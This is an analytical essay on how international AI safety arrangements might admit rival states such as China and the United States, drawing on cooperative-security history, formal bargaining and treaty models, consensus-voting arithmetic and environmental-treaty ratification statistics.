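# Inclusive Multilateral AI Safety Arrangements among States and Developers with Divergent Values

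## What inclusive arrangements are and whom they have to include

Governments cannot manage the dangers of advanced AI through domestic policy alone, because an accident or a misused system in one country can hurt people in another. Since 2023 they have set up summits, networks and agreements on AI safety, and the founders of each had to decide who may join. That decision is hard when it involves a rival power. If several governments want common tests for the most capable AI systems before companies release them, they can admit a rival whose companies build such systems and negotiate with a government they distrust, or they can proceed without it and write rules that don't cover a large part of the danger.

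In 2026, the question of whom inclusive arrangements have to include is mostly about the United States and China. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level. The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes China as the only country besides America with genuine frontier capability. A looser definition of the frontier would add other countries, but the top two would stay the same. The United States has lately pursued agreements both without China and with it. In November 2026 it and nine partners, including Japan, India and Qatar, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and stopping the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the American government's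 current term for AI). A few days later President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where officials planned to work out how the two countries could warn each other of AI safety problems.

An inclusive arrangement is a body or agreement that admits members without requiring them to share political values. A like-minded club picks its members because they already share values or an alliance. Some clubs use a values test, which requires members to commit to stated political values, such as democracy or human rights, before they can join. A club can include non-democracies, as when Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the November declaration.

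### Attending, deciding and being bound

A government can be included in an arrangement because its officials attend, because it has a say in decisions, or because the rules bind it and the companies under its law. It can easily be included in one of these ways but not the others.

A host gives up little by letting others attend a meeting, but attending doesn't necessarily give them a say in decisions. China took part in Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and companies now sit in on many intergovernmental meetings about AI. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) drew on public documents and direct observation of UN and military-AI debates, and concluded that states still control the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation of agreements, though the line between states and everyone else may look blurred. Members' power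 also depends on the decision rule. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so each new member with a say gets a veto. Founders who want to include a rival without giving it a veto can use tiered membership, in which groups of members have different rights, duties or access to information.

It can be unclear whom an arrangement binds, because a state may join while the developers on its soil remain, in practice, outside it. In September 2026, Trump and Xi apparently agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. But Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* points out that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the US government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

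For the same reason, it is a mistake to measure inclusiveness by counting signatures. Coverage, the share of the relevant activity that participants carry out, matters more for safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety, and treats this as a severe lack of participation. That may be right, but the count does not measure coverage. In the autumn of 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The Indian Express noted that the United States, China and India did not sign. The twenty-one signatories therefore account for very little of frontier AI development. An agreement between the United States and China alone would have far better coverage,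 but it would not count as multilateral under the usual definition, adopted by Natorski, which requires at least three states.

### Which values diverge

Among states, the phrase "divergent values" covers differences of political system, a quarrel over what AI governance is for, and unequal appetites for risk.

States with different political systems define AI "safety" differently. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) contrasted the approaches of Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU, which rest on rights and democratic values, with that of China, where officials define risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a compilation of statements from the two countries, found that experts on both sides seem to share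 an understanding of some concrete safety and security problems. The Chinese discussion also included "content that violates Socialist values", such as content that might incite people to subvert state power. Whether two such governments can agree therefore depends a good deal on the subject of the talks. They could plausibly agree on a test of whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, but an attempt at a joint test for harmful content would fail immediately.

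The quarrel over purpose sets rights against sovereignty and development. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to put numbers on it. They read the founding texts of fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions and scored each at 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on several families of principles. They then computed

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety),

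which can run from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act came out at −2, the Council of Europe's AI convention at −1.5, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel at 0, and the statement on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies at +2. The ordering is believable, though the team did not check whether other coders would assign the same scores. The formula has a more awkward feature for anyone interested in safety. It puts safety on the same side as rights and subtracts both from sovereignty. A body that cared equally about preventing AI accidents and respecting sovereignty, and had no view on rights, would land in the middle of the scale and look like a body with no strong purpose, although it is roughly what advocates of an inclusive safety arrangement want. The combination is not exotic either: the action plan that China published in 2025 lists "safety and controllability" among its principles, beside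 respect for sovereignty.

Allies differ in how much AI risk they will accept. The EU has binding law graded by risk, while the United States prefers voluntary commitments. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in 2026 that Washington rejected any centralised international control of AI. In 2024, Chatham House noted that even Western governments with similar frameworks disagreed about how to define levels of risk and what to require of developers. A values test therefore selects for democracy or human rights, but not necessarily for caution.

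Developers differ from one another too, and not always along national lines. They compete for customers and staff, which makes some safety measures harder to adopt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which includes a plan for an American-led partnership of allies and companies, warns that very strict security would probably hurt recruitment and slow research. Companies also disagree about whether to publish models for anyone to download and alter. The former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying debated this with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at an event beside the Paris AI summit of February 2025. According to Fu's *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Chinese companies mostly favour open release, which lets people find and repair faults sooner, while Bengio feared misuse but granted that openness makes problems easier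 to spot. No later agreement can recall a published model, so this disagreement affects what an arrangement could control.

In September 2026, leading American technology companies pledged at the White House to monitor their models internally and accept outside auditors. The pledge is voluntary, and Lee and Hedlin observe that it neither requires companies to report to regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting.

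### Grounds for admission

Founders have used or proposed six main grounds for admitting members. The examples below follow the coding by Guey and colleagues, except for jurisdiction, which is not one of their categories.

| Ground | What a candidate needs | Example | A rival that has frontier developers is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The host's choice | Bletchley and Seoul summits | in or out, as the host prefers |
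| Capability | Capacity that the members' work requires | OECD AI Principles | in, if the test concerns AI |
| Jurisdiction | Legal authority over frontier developers | Proposals only | in, by definition |
| Region | Territory in the area | African Union strategy, ASEAN guide, EU AI Act | usually out |
| Values test | Commitment to stated political values | Global Partnership on AI, G7 Hiroshima Process | out, if its political system fails the test |
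| Statehood | Sovereignty | UNESCO recommendation, UN dialogue | in, with everybody else |

Of the fifteen cases, four have a values test, including the international network of AI safety institutes. Another four are open to any state, three are regional, and one selects members by capability. Guey and colleagues label the remaining three, the two summits and the BRICS statement, simply as clubs. On their reading, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China announced in 2025, belongs with the bodies open to any state.

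The danger from advanced AI most directly supports including the states with jurisdiction over frontier developers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes this case in passing when it says that it may be important for governance to reach all countries, particularly those whose firms are on the frontier. A body limited to states with frontier developers would be tiny and would exclude nearly all the people who have to live with the results. Admitting every state would solve that problem, but it would bring in close to two hundred governments, most of them without a frontier developer to regulate. Real designs will probably combine the two criteria by using tiers of membership.

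### Security with an adversary

The idea that a country might make itself safer by working with its adversary predates concern about AI. Its best-known statement came from an independent commission on disarmament led by Olof Palme, the former Swedish prime minister. The Palme Commission, which had both American and Soviet members according to an essay on the website of Moscow's Institute of Europe, adopted its report, *Common Security*, in April 1982. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) explains that no country can obtain lasting security by its own military decisions, because its security also depends on how potential adversaries act and react. Countries must therefore seek it, in Palme's words, "not against the adversary but with him". An entry in *The Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon*, *Common Security* (2007), lists the commission's six principles.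 The most relevant to divergent values is that governments should avoid "linkages" between arms negotiations and political events, so that they can negotiate on arms while still disagreeing about other matters.

Ten years later, three American strategists, Carter, Perry and Steinbruner (1992), proposed in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* that the major military establishments cooperate in an "inclusive international security arrangement". Steinbruner's later entry *Cooperative Security*, in the *International Encyclopedia of Political Science*, traces the idea to the late Cold War, when Western analysts conceded that Soviet forces that looked ready to overrun Western Europe might be meant for defense. If so, the two sides could negotiate confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as advance notice of an exercise, that lower the risk of one side misreading the other's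 intentions. Each side would accept the other's right to defend its territory and would restrain its own capacity to attack.

Cooperative security means reducing danger through rules, transparency and checks agreed with potential adversaries, whereas an alliance reduces it by preparing against them. Cohen and Mihalka (2001), in *Cooperative Security*, describe an alliance as directed at an external threat, while Mihalka defines cooperative security as activity to make war less likely "that is not directed at any specific state". Both models have advocates in AI. The allied partnership proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would keep its computing clusters inside the United States, guarded by the American national security community, and give allies limited access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) instead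 argues from the Cold War that adversaries with catastrophic capabilities must build cooperative frameworks.

Carnegie Quarterly's *Cooperative Engagement* (1994), a summary of a large study by Steinbruner and others, says that a cooperative security system works by consent, needs enough transparency for members to see each other complying, and can tolerate no significant holdouts. It also presupposes "fundamentally compatible security objectives". Cohen and Mihalka disagree about whether compatible objectives require shared values. Cohen holds that members must share basic liberal democratic values, and blames the failure of the League of Nations largely on its mixture of democracy, fascism and communism. Mihalka replies that states without common values can cooperate if their rulers expect a common future and think they will do better together, though such states may avoid war with one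 another and still fail to agree on a threat from elsewhere. There is little evidence from AI on this point, but Mihalka's position seems easier to apply to AI because it requires only that both governments fear the same accident.

Steinbruner acknowledged that the practical results were limited. The American programme that grew out of these ideas spent about $1.8 billion between 1991 and 2007 and helped to deactivate roughly 2,500 weapons delivery systems in the former Soviet arsenal. But the United States and Russia kept their nuclear forces aimed at each other throughout, which limited their cooperation. Realist scholars, who think that national interests inevitably conflict and that only superior power protects them, rejected the idea in principle.

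### Five questions for the evidence

Sceptics expect that admitting rivals will lower an agreement's ambition, meaning how far it requires members to change what they would otherwise have done, because everyone will settle for what the most reluctant member will accept. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sketches a standards process with China added, which would focus mainly on standards that build mutual trust. Defenders reply that AI safety may be a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor, and that strict rules are worth little while that actor stays outside.

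Inclusion may slow decisions. UN experts first met to discuss state conduct in cyberspace in 2004, and agreed on eleven voluntary norms only in 2015. The Indian Express article takes this as proof both that such a process cannot keep pace with AI and that consensus norms are achievable only if the main adversaries take part.

Exclusion may lead states to form competing blocs. When asked about the supply-chain declaration of November 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", and Guey and colleagues read China's new organization as the work of states dissatisfied with the existing clubs. But a rival with its own ambitions might have built a bloc even if it had been invited to join. In that case, a club that waited for it would only lose time.

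Cooperation could leak useful or dangerous knowledge. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a joint international laboratory, treats inclusive membership as a core incentive for states but acknowledges that the consortium may have to be selective for fear of misuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) offers the more hopeful view that some safety advances give little competitive edge, so rivals can share them, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

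Mihalka's examples are mixed on whether promises between distrustful parties hold. Governments outlawed poison-gas projectiles in 1874 and again in 1899, but gas still caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War. In the Second World War, when retaliation was certain, none of the major combatants used it.

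## Models of membership, ambition and speed

Sceptics say that admitting rivals to an agreement weakens what it requires of everyone. Political scientists and economists have built formal models to find out when that is true. These models represent each government by one or two numbers, such as how strict a rule it wants, and are used to work out which agreements those governments would sign. Their results differ, mostly because the models start from different assumptions, so which results apply to AI depends on which assumptions fit it.

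### A committed core

The standard argument for starting with few members comes from a 1998 article by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) illustrates it with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water. Each state has a preferred limit on pollution, and the members choose a single limit by simple majority vote, so the median member's preferred limit is adopted. If all eleven join, the median member is the sixth-strictest state. If only the five strictest join, it is the third-strictest, and the limit is much tighter. On this argument, the founders should begin with the committed states and admit the others as they become more willing.

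The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose five states are negotiating a common standard for testing advanced AI systems before release. On a scale of strictness where 0 means no requirement, they prefer 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2, and each will accept a standard up to twice as strict as it prefers. If only the first three negotiate, they settle on 8, their median preference. If all five must agree, the standard cannot exceed 4, because the state that prefers 2 will refuse anything higher.

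In this example, all the loss comes from admitting the fifth state. The fourth would accept 8, so the first three could admit it and lose nothing. The effect of admitting a candidate depends on the most it will accept, and a government can disagree substantially with the founders and still accept what they want.

The club's standard is twice as strict as the five-state agreement's, but it applies only to the club's share of frontier activity. If outsiders do nothing, the club's coverage-weighted strictness is 8 times that share. The five-state agreement achieves 4, so the club does better only if it holds more than half of the activity. A club with 25% achieves 2, and one with 60% achieves 4.8.

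This result depends heavily on the assumption that outsiders do nothing. If the two outsiders instead took the precautions they prefer, at 4 and 2, and split the remaining share equally, a club with 25% would reach 4.25 and come out slightly ahead. The break-even share would drop from 50% to 20%. People who argue about whether to wait for a rival may really disagree about what the rival would do if left alone.

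### The most important members

Victor, who studies climate policy, also wants small groups, but he picks the members differently. He starts from political scientist Arild Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, under which the least enthusiastic party sets the limit when a rule binds only those who consent to it. In the example, that limit is 4. *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor, 2006) proposed reducing the number of participants and tailoring membership to the most important countries. A decade later, Victor thought his diagnosis still held: negotiators had sought binding agreements among all nations and had achieved almost nothing. By then others had reached similar conclusions, including a writer quoted in Falkner (2015) who wanted a small group of "Climate Great Powers" to explore bargains unavailable in the UN talks.

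This strategy is hard to apply to climate change because emissions are spread across many countries. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, point out that the two largest emitters, China and the United States, account for 23% and 12% of net world emissions, so no small group can readily solve the problem. In the example above, a club with 35% of the activity and a standard of 8 would score 2.8, well short of 4.

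Frontier AI is much more concentrated, which should make a small group more effective. But in AI the two ways of choosing a small group produce different groups. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would start with the keenest states, while Victor would start with the most important ones, the United States and China. It is far from clear that either is among the keenest. Victor's group would be small but not like-minded, and Underdal's law would still apply because either country could refuse whatever it disliked. The group would only avoid being held back by states that matter little to the problem.

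### Different commitments for different members

Gilligan objects that the trade-off Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe depends on every member adopting the same policy. If a reluctant state may sign up to an easier commitment, the committed states have no reason to relax theirs. The reluctant state wants permission to pollute more itself, so letting the others pollute more would not satisfy it.

In his own model each state chooses its level of pollution, *x*. It has an ideal level for itself, *z*, and would like everyone else to pollute nothing. Its loss is

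(own *x* − own *z*)² + the sum of *x*² over all the other states.

In one bargaining model, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that may set a different pollution limit for each member. The treaty takes effect if every invited state accepts it; otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random. If a member later exceeds its limit, the others punish it by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels.

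Gilligan solves the model for five states. Four have an ideal level of 1, and the fifth, the reluctant one, has an ideal level of 2. He compares a treaty among all five with one among only the first four, who have somehow agreed to exclude the fifth.

| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the proposer) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
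| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Admitting the reluctant state, state 5, makes the others more ambitious overall. When state 5 cuts back, states 2, 3 and 4 gain more than they need to be willing to sign, so the proposer can ask more of them without losing their signatures. The proposer takes a little of the gain for itself.

Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in the model. State 5 would be better off outside the treaty, with a loss of 0.55 instead of 0.74, because it could benefit from the others' restraint while polluting as much as it liked. It signs only because the model requires unanimity among the invited states, so its refusal would hold up the treaty for everyone. In practice, the other four could go ahead without it, and state 5 would know that.

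Gilligan thinks his model fits the founding of several large agreements. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, began with about 60% of the world's market economies and soon included India, one of the most protectionist states. He found no sign that its founders worried that broad membership would make the agreement shallower. The European Union does face a trade-off between breadth and depth where it needs a single policy. Before monetary union, governments discussed letting a "hard core" of members go first, because all members of a currency union share one money supply. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, which set off a trade dispute with the United States.

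An AI agreement could set a single policy for all members or let commitments vary between them. A ban on building a certain type of system is a single policy, and so is a shared test with one pass mark. Spending on safety research and the number of inspectors a state admits can vary. Negotiators therefore have some influence over whether they face a trade-off, because they choose what to negotiate about.

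Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, observe that a uniform treaty offers every state the same deal regardless of how hard compliance is for it, so some states receive more incentive than they need. Bilateral deals can be tailored to each state but require more negotiation. If every pair of states negotiated its own deal, five states would need 10 deals and thirty would need 435.

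### When the weakest member decides the outcome

In Gilligan's model the harms from different states add up, whereas in a weakest-link problem only the least careful actor counts. To show how much this matters, the table below compares four arrangements among the five states with preferences 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2, first by coverage-weighted strictness and then by the strictness of the least careful state. It assumes that the club's members have equal shares of its activity, that the other two states split the rest equally, and that a state will accept the same maximum in a separate commitment as in a common one.

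| Arrangement | Club holds 25% | Club holds 60% | Least careful state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three at 8, outsiders do nothing | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| All five at 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Each at its own preferred level | 4.25 | 6.0 | 2 |
| First four at 8, the fifth at 4 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 4 |

If efforts add up, letting each state adopt its own preferred level beats the common standard at either share, because the strict states do much more than 4 and this outweighs the fifth state doing less. In a weakest-link problem, the same freedom is harmful because it lowers the minimum from 4 to 2. The club does worst in that case, with a minimum of 0, and would even if it held 95% of frontier activity.

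The last row is the closest to Gilligan's treaty. Each state has a separate commitment, but it has bargained over that commitment and promised more than it would have chosen alone. This arrangement does at least as well as the others in every column, but founders may still have reasons not to choose it. The fourth state, which would have accepted 8, can see that the fifth was allowed 4 and has every reason to ask for the same. If it succeeds, the two weighted figures fall to 5.0 and 6.4. Companies in the strict states may also lose business to companies under the easier terms, and their governments might then no longer accept 8. Designers of AI institutions have nonetheless taken up the idea of tiers. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a core track for governing advanced AI and a broader one for its public benefits.

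AI safety is only partly a weakest-link problem. Research on how to make systems safe accumulates, and one country's lack of effort doesn't cancel another's discoveries. The publication of a dangerous model is much closer to a pure weakest-link problem, since a single careless developer is enough to release one.

Accidents probably lie in between. Imagine five developers, four of whom each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, while the fifth has a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 5.4%. If the four careful developers halve their risk, the total falls to 5.2%. If the careless one halves its own, the total falls to 2.9%. The weakest link therefore accounts for most of the total risk when individual risks are very unequal, but much less of it when they are similar. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.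 The reasoning also applies only to actors that can cause the accident. A state without any frontier developer may be very lax without adding to this risk, though it may start to add to it if someone publishes or steals a model.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world government to make a state join a treaty or stay in it. In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which environmental treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A simplified version of his model shows why his results were discouraging.

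In a simple model, ten identical states can each take a precaution that costs the state 1 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. No state will act alone, because the cost of 1 exceeds its own benefit of 0.3. If four states act together, each receives 1.2 at a cost of 1, so all four gain. If one of them leaves, the other three would receive only 0.9 each, so they stop too, and the state that left loses its net gain of 0.2. But a fifth state has no reason to join, because it already receives 1.2 without acting, and joining would add only 0.3 at a cost of 1. The treaty therefore stays at four members and produces a total net benefit of 8, while full cooperation would produce 20.

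If the benefit doubles to 0.6, two states are enough to make the precaution worthwhile, so the stable treaty shrinks to two members. It produces 10 out of a possible 50. Cooperation has become more valuable, but the treaty achieves a smaller fraction of what it could. If AI governance has this structure, a growing sense of danger won't by itself bring about a broad agreement.

Later models weaken this result. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, where members cooperate only partly, a treaty can be large, and one that starts small can grow. The trade-off is then between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and those that are broad, shallow and short-lived.

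In a weakest-link problem, a state can't free ride on others' efforts, because relaxing its own standards lowers everyone's safety, including its own. If all governments understood this and wanted the same level of safety, each would only need to be confident that the others would match it. The weakest-link worry therefore doesn't simply compound Barrett's pessimism. However, rivalry can bring back the temptation to relax standards, because a laxer state may gain market share or military advantage even as it makes itself less safe.

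### What entry rules can do

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) assumed that states design institutions to serve their own goals, and asked which entry rules a sensible group of states would choose. They offered three conjectures about membership.

Their first conjecture was that membership will be more restrictive when members have strong incentives to cheat. Cheating is harder to deal with in a large group, and when one member breaks the rules, the others may have to suspend cooperation among themselves to punish it. The second was that membership will be more restrictive when states are unsure of one another's intentions. Demanding entry conditions help reveal those intentions, because states that mean to cooperate will accept conditions that deter states planning to cheat. The third was that membership will be more inclusive when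 states disagree over who gains more. Two rivals may each see the other's gain as a loss, but this matters less in a larger group, where members also have more ways to trade concessions.

All three conditions seem to hold for advanced AI. A developer could gain a lot by cheating, governments distrust one another's aims, and both Washington and Beijing care about who is ahead. The first two conjectures support a small body and the third a large one. Koremenos and colleagues did not derive the conjectures formally and say that they need not be consistent with one another, so it would be a mistake to choose a size by counting the conjectures on each side.

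The second conjecture is the most useful for judging a values test. An entry condition reveals intentions only if it is harder to accept for a state that plans to break the rules than for one that plans to keep them. An autocracy may find it very hard to commit to democracy, but that difficulty has little to do with whether its laboratories are careful. A requirement to admit inspectors would be a better signal, and a democracy might fail to meet it. Koremenos and colleagues similarly observe that a state's willingness to accept nuclear inspections reveals something about its goals before the inspectors have found anything.

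They expected each member's influence to shrink as membership grows, and states that contribute more to have more say. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, for example, give more votes to the large economies that supply their capital. States give up their own vetoes because they benefit when other states lose theirs too.

### Consensus, majorities and time

Vetoes slow agreement more when more members hold them. If each of n members independently accepts a draft with probability 0.9, the draft passes under a consensus rule with probability 0.9^n.

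| Rule | 10 members | 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 35% | 4% |
| Two-thirds majority | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each round were a fresh attempt, a group of ten would need about three rounds on average to reach consensus, and a group of thirty about twenty-four. For thirty members to do as well as ten, each would have to accept drafts nearly 97% of the time. Under the two-thirds rule, a larger membership helps slightly, because a large group is unlikely to contain enough refusals to block the draft. An unpopular draft would still usually fail. If each member accepts with probability 0.6, ten members would reach a two-thirds majority 38% of the time, and thirty members 29% of the time.

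Governments often decide in blocs, and a bloc behaves like a single member. If thirty states form three blocs of ten, and each bloc accepts a draft with probability 0.9, consensus succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 4% if all thirty decided independently. Rivalry between blocs makes consensus less likely. Two blocs that each accept half of all drafts would both accept a quarter of them if they judged independently, but none if each rejected whatever the other accepted, however few states were involved. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how slow an AI body would be, since thirty states that follow Washington and Beijing might behave like a body of two.

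Side payments also break the independence assumption. Members can win over a reluctant state with money, technology or a concession on another subject, which raises the chance of agreement. But under a consensus rule, a state that likes the draft may pretend to dislike it to get a side payment. Koremenos and colleagues list this kind of hold-up among the drawbacks of linking many issues in one negotiation. Successive rounds are not independent either, because negotiators revise the draft to meet the last round's objections. Each revision makes consensus more likely but usually weakens the text, so a large group can reach consensus quickly if it is willing to accept a weak agreement.

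Majority voting among sovereign states has its own limit, because outvoted states can leave. In the earlier example, a two-thirds majority of the five states requires four votes, and four states would accept a standard of 8. If they adopted it over the fifth state's objection, the fifth would leave, and the result would be the same as a club of four. A rule that lets members of an AI body outvote the United States or China would bind that country only as long as it wanted to remain a member.

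Trade talks offer some rough support for the idea that negotiations take longer with more participants. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs under the GATT, whereas the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and had 125 parties, took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses this comparison to show that negotiations become more onerous as participation and stakes rise. The comparison can't separate the effect of participation from that of stakes, since the later round also covered many more subjects.

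### One body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked the broader question of whether a single international organisation should govern AI or the existing patchwork of bodies would be enough. They relied on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements and did not use a formal model.

Centralisation has advantages. A powerful central body influences what happens outside it. For example, the drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization. A single forum is also cheaper to attend, which matters to poorer states and to civil society groups that can't send people to every meeting. Separate bodies can also work against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing the chemicals it restricted with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases.

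The drawbacks they saw in a central body were slowness, brittleness and a trade-off between breadth and depth. New technologies are hard to regulate centrally when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both conditions hold for AI. A central body that fails may also discredit later and better attempts. They thought such a body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation."

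Their main example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators expected opposition in the US Senate, so they chose a structure of pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which the president could accept on his own authority. This made the agreement weaker for everyone, and the United States stayed only for a time. Paris let each state set its own level, which is supposed to remove the trade-off in Gilligan's model, but flexible commitments protect ambition only if other members have a say in them. In that model, members bargain over one another's limits and punish whoever exceeds them. A system in which each state announces its own pledge is more like the third row of the strictness table, where states do what they would have chosen anyway.

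Cihon and colleagues suggested that a "critical mass" approach might achieve both breadth and depth. Negotiators would split military AI, for example, into separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify some without accepting them all. The drawback is that states can then choose the forum that suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, which they moved from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization over the protests of developing states. Cihon and colleagues did not firmly recommend either one body or many. They thought that the exact design would matter more than the degree of centralisation, and they warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would only add complexity. That seems right, and it applies to most of the models above as well.

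### Where the numbers come from

Every calculation in this section rests on assumptions about what states want. The five-state example put the strictest states in the club and the lax ones outside, but nobody knows whether this matches the real world. If the United States and China are the states at 4 and 2, a club of committed states would have strict rules but hardly any frontier activity to apply them to. The signatories of the 2026 call for human control of AI may be in roughly that position.

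Asking governments doesn't settle what standards they would accept, because a state that would accept a standard of 4 has good reason to say it could never go above 2. Koremenos and colleagues note that states may misrepresent their preferences through their actions as well as their words, so even a walkout may be a bargaining move.

A single scale of strictness also oversimplifies what governments want. One government might want very strict tests for biological weapons risk but refuse to report any incident to foreigners, while another wants the reverse. The two could trade concessions, but a model with one dimension would show only their disagreement. The same problem affects attempts to test the trade-off between depth and participation on real treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that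 depth itself has several dimensions.

Preferences can also change, sometimes because of membership. Constructivist scholars hold that international institutions spread norms, so a government may come to want something it did not want when it joined. Koremenos and colleagues accept that this happens but leave it out of their framework, and in Gilligan's model each state's ideal level stays fixed. If officials who sit in the same meetings for ten years come to share a view of AI accidents, the state that entered at 2 might end at 5, and the case for admitting it early would be stronger than these calculations make it appear. An election or a new military use for AI could equally move the state the other way.

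## Treaty statistics and laboratory experiments

If strict terms put governments off, strict treaties should have fewer members than lenient ones. To check this for environmental treaties, Bernauer and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global treaties and protocols that any country could join. The totals, as of 2006, ranged from 1 to 180. Their statistical model controlled for each treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open.

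### Strict treaties and their members

They read each treaty and noted whether it had certain features, rather than ranking treaties from shallow to deep. The table gives the difference in ratifications between treaties with a feature and otherwise similar treaties without it.

| Feature | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
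| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34%, not significant if protocols are left out |

Treaties with numerical targets had fewer members, which is consistent with the argument for starting with a committed core. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no clear difference to membership, though one might expect them to worry a government at least as much as a target does. Bernauer and colleagues concede that these clauses may be too weak in environmental treaties to deter anyone from joining. Their yes-or-no coding also treats a treaty with annual reporting the same as one that lets foreign inspectors into a factory. They tried finer scales but could not classify most of the treaties reliably. The result on monitoring therefore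 probably doesn't apply to AI, where useful checks might require access to company or military computing centres.

The figure for developing countries means that treaties offering them assistance had about seven and a half times as many members. That ratio can't hold in general. For the Convention on the High Seas, which offers no assistance, the model predicts 56 ratifications, close to the actual 59. If the convention had offered assistance, the model would predict 419, more than twice the number of countries in the world. The ratio is probably so high partly because negotiators offer assistance in the treaties they want everyone to join. The effect was also strongest among the poorest countries, so it is weak evidence about the United States or China, neither of which would join an AI agreement for the money. Knowledge might be a better inducement. Bernauer and colleagues cite Barrett's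 argument that states have more reason to ratify a treaty if it keeps its joint research from outsiders.

A secondary check is more relevant to bodies whose members have divergent values. The main results held for ratifications by democracies alone and for ratifications by autocracies alone. Treaties that attracted many democracies also tended to attract many autocracies, so a state's political system does not seem to determine which environmental duties it will accept. Whether this is also true of AI is much less certain, because governments may see AI rules as a threat to their rule, while few see a convention on migratory species that way.

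The count also gives every country equal weight, so it does not measure coverage. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases appears in the data as a success, with 109 ratifications against a predicted 64, although the United States had withdrawn from it.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, lists this study among the few tests that compare different agreements, and notes that these tests have found little support for a trade-off. But such comparisons don't show what happens to a single agreement as it adds members, which is what founders need to know when deciding whether to admit a rival.

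### Treaties that nobody wrote

Researchers can count ratifications only for treaties that exist. Governments negotiate treaties that they expect to join, and they drop or soften drafts that would drive important states away, so ratification counts can completely hide a trade-off between strict terms and wide participation.

Suppose negotiators plan ten treaties, each of which would attract 100 states without inspections. Inspections would not affect membership in five of them but would cut it to 20 in each of the other five. The negotiators foresee this and put inspections only into the first five. All ten treaties end up with 100 members, so a researcher who compares them will conclude that inspections do not reduce membership. Inspections in all ten would have cut average membership to 60.

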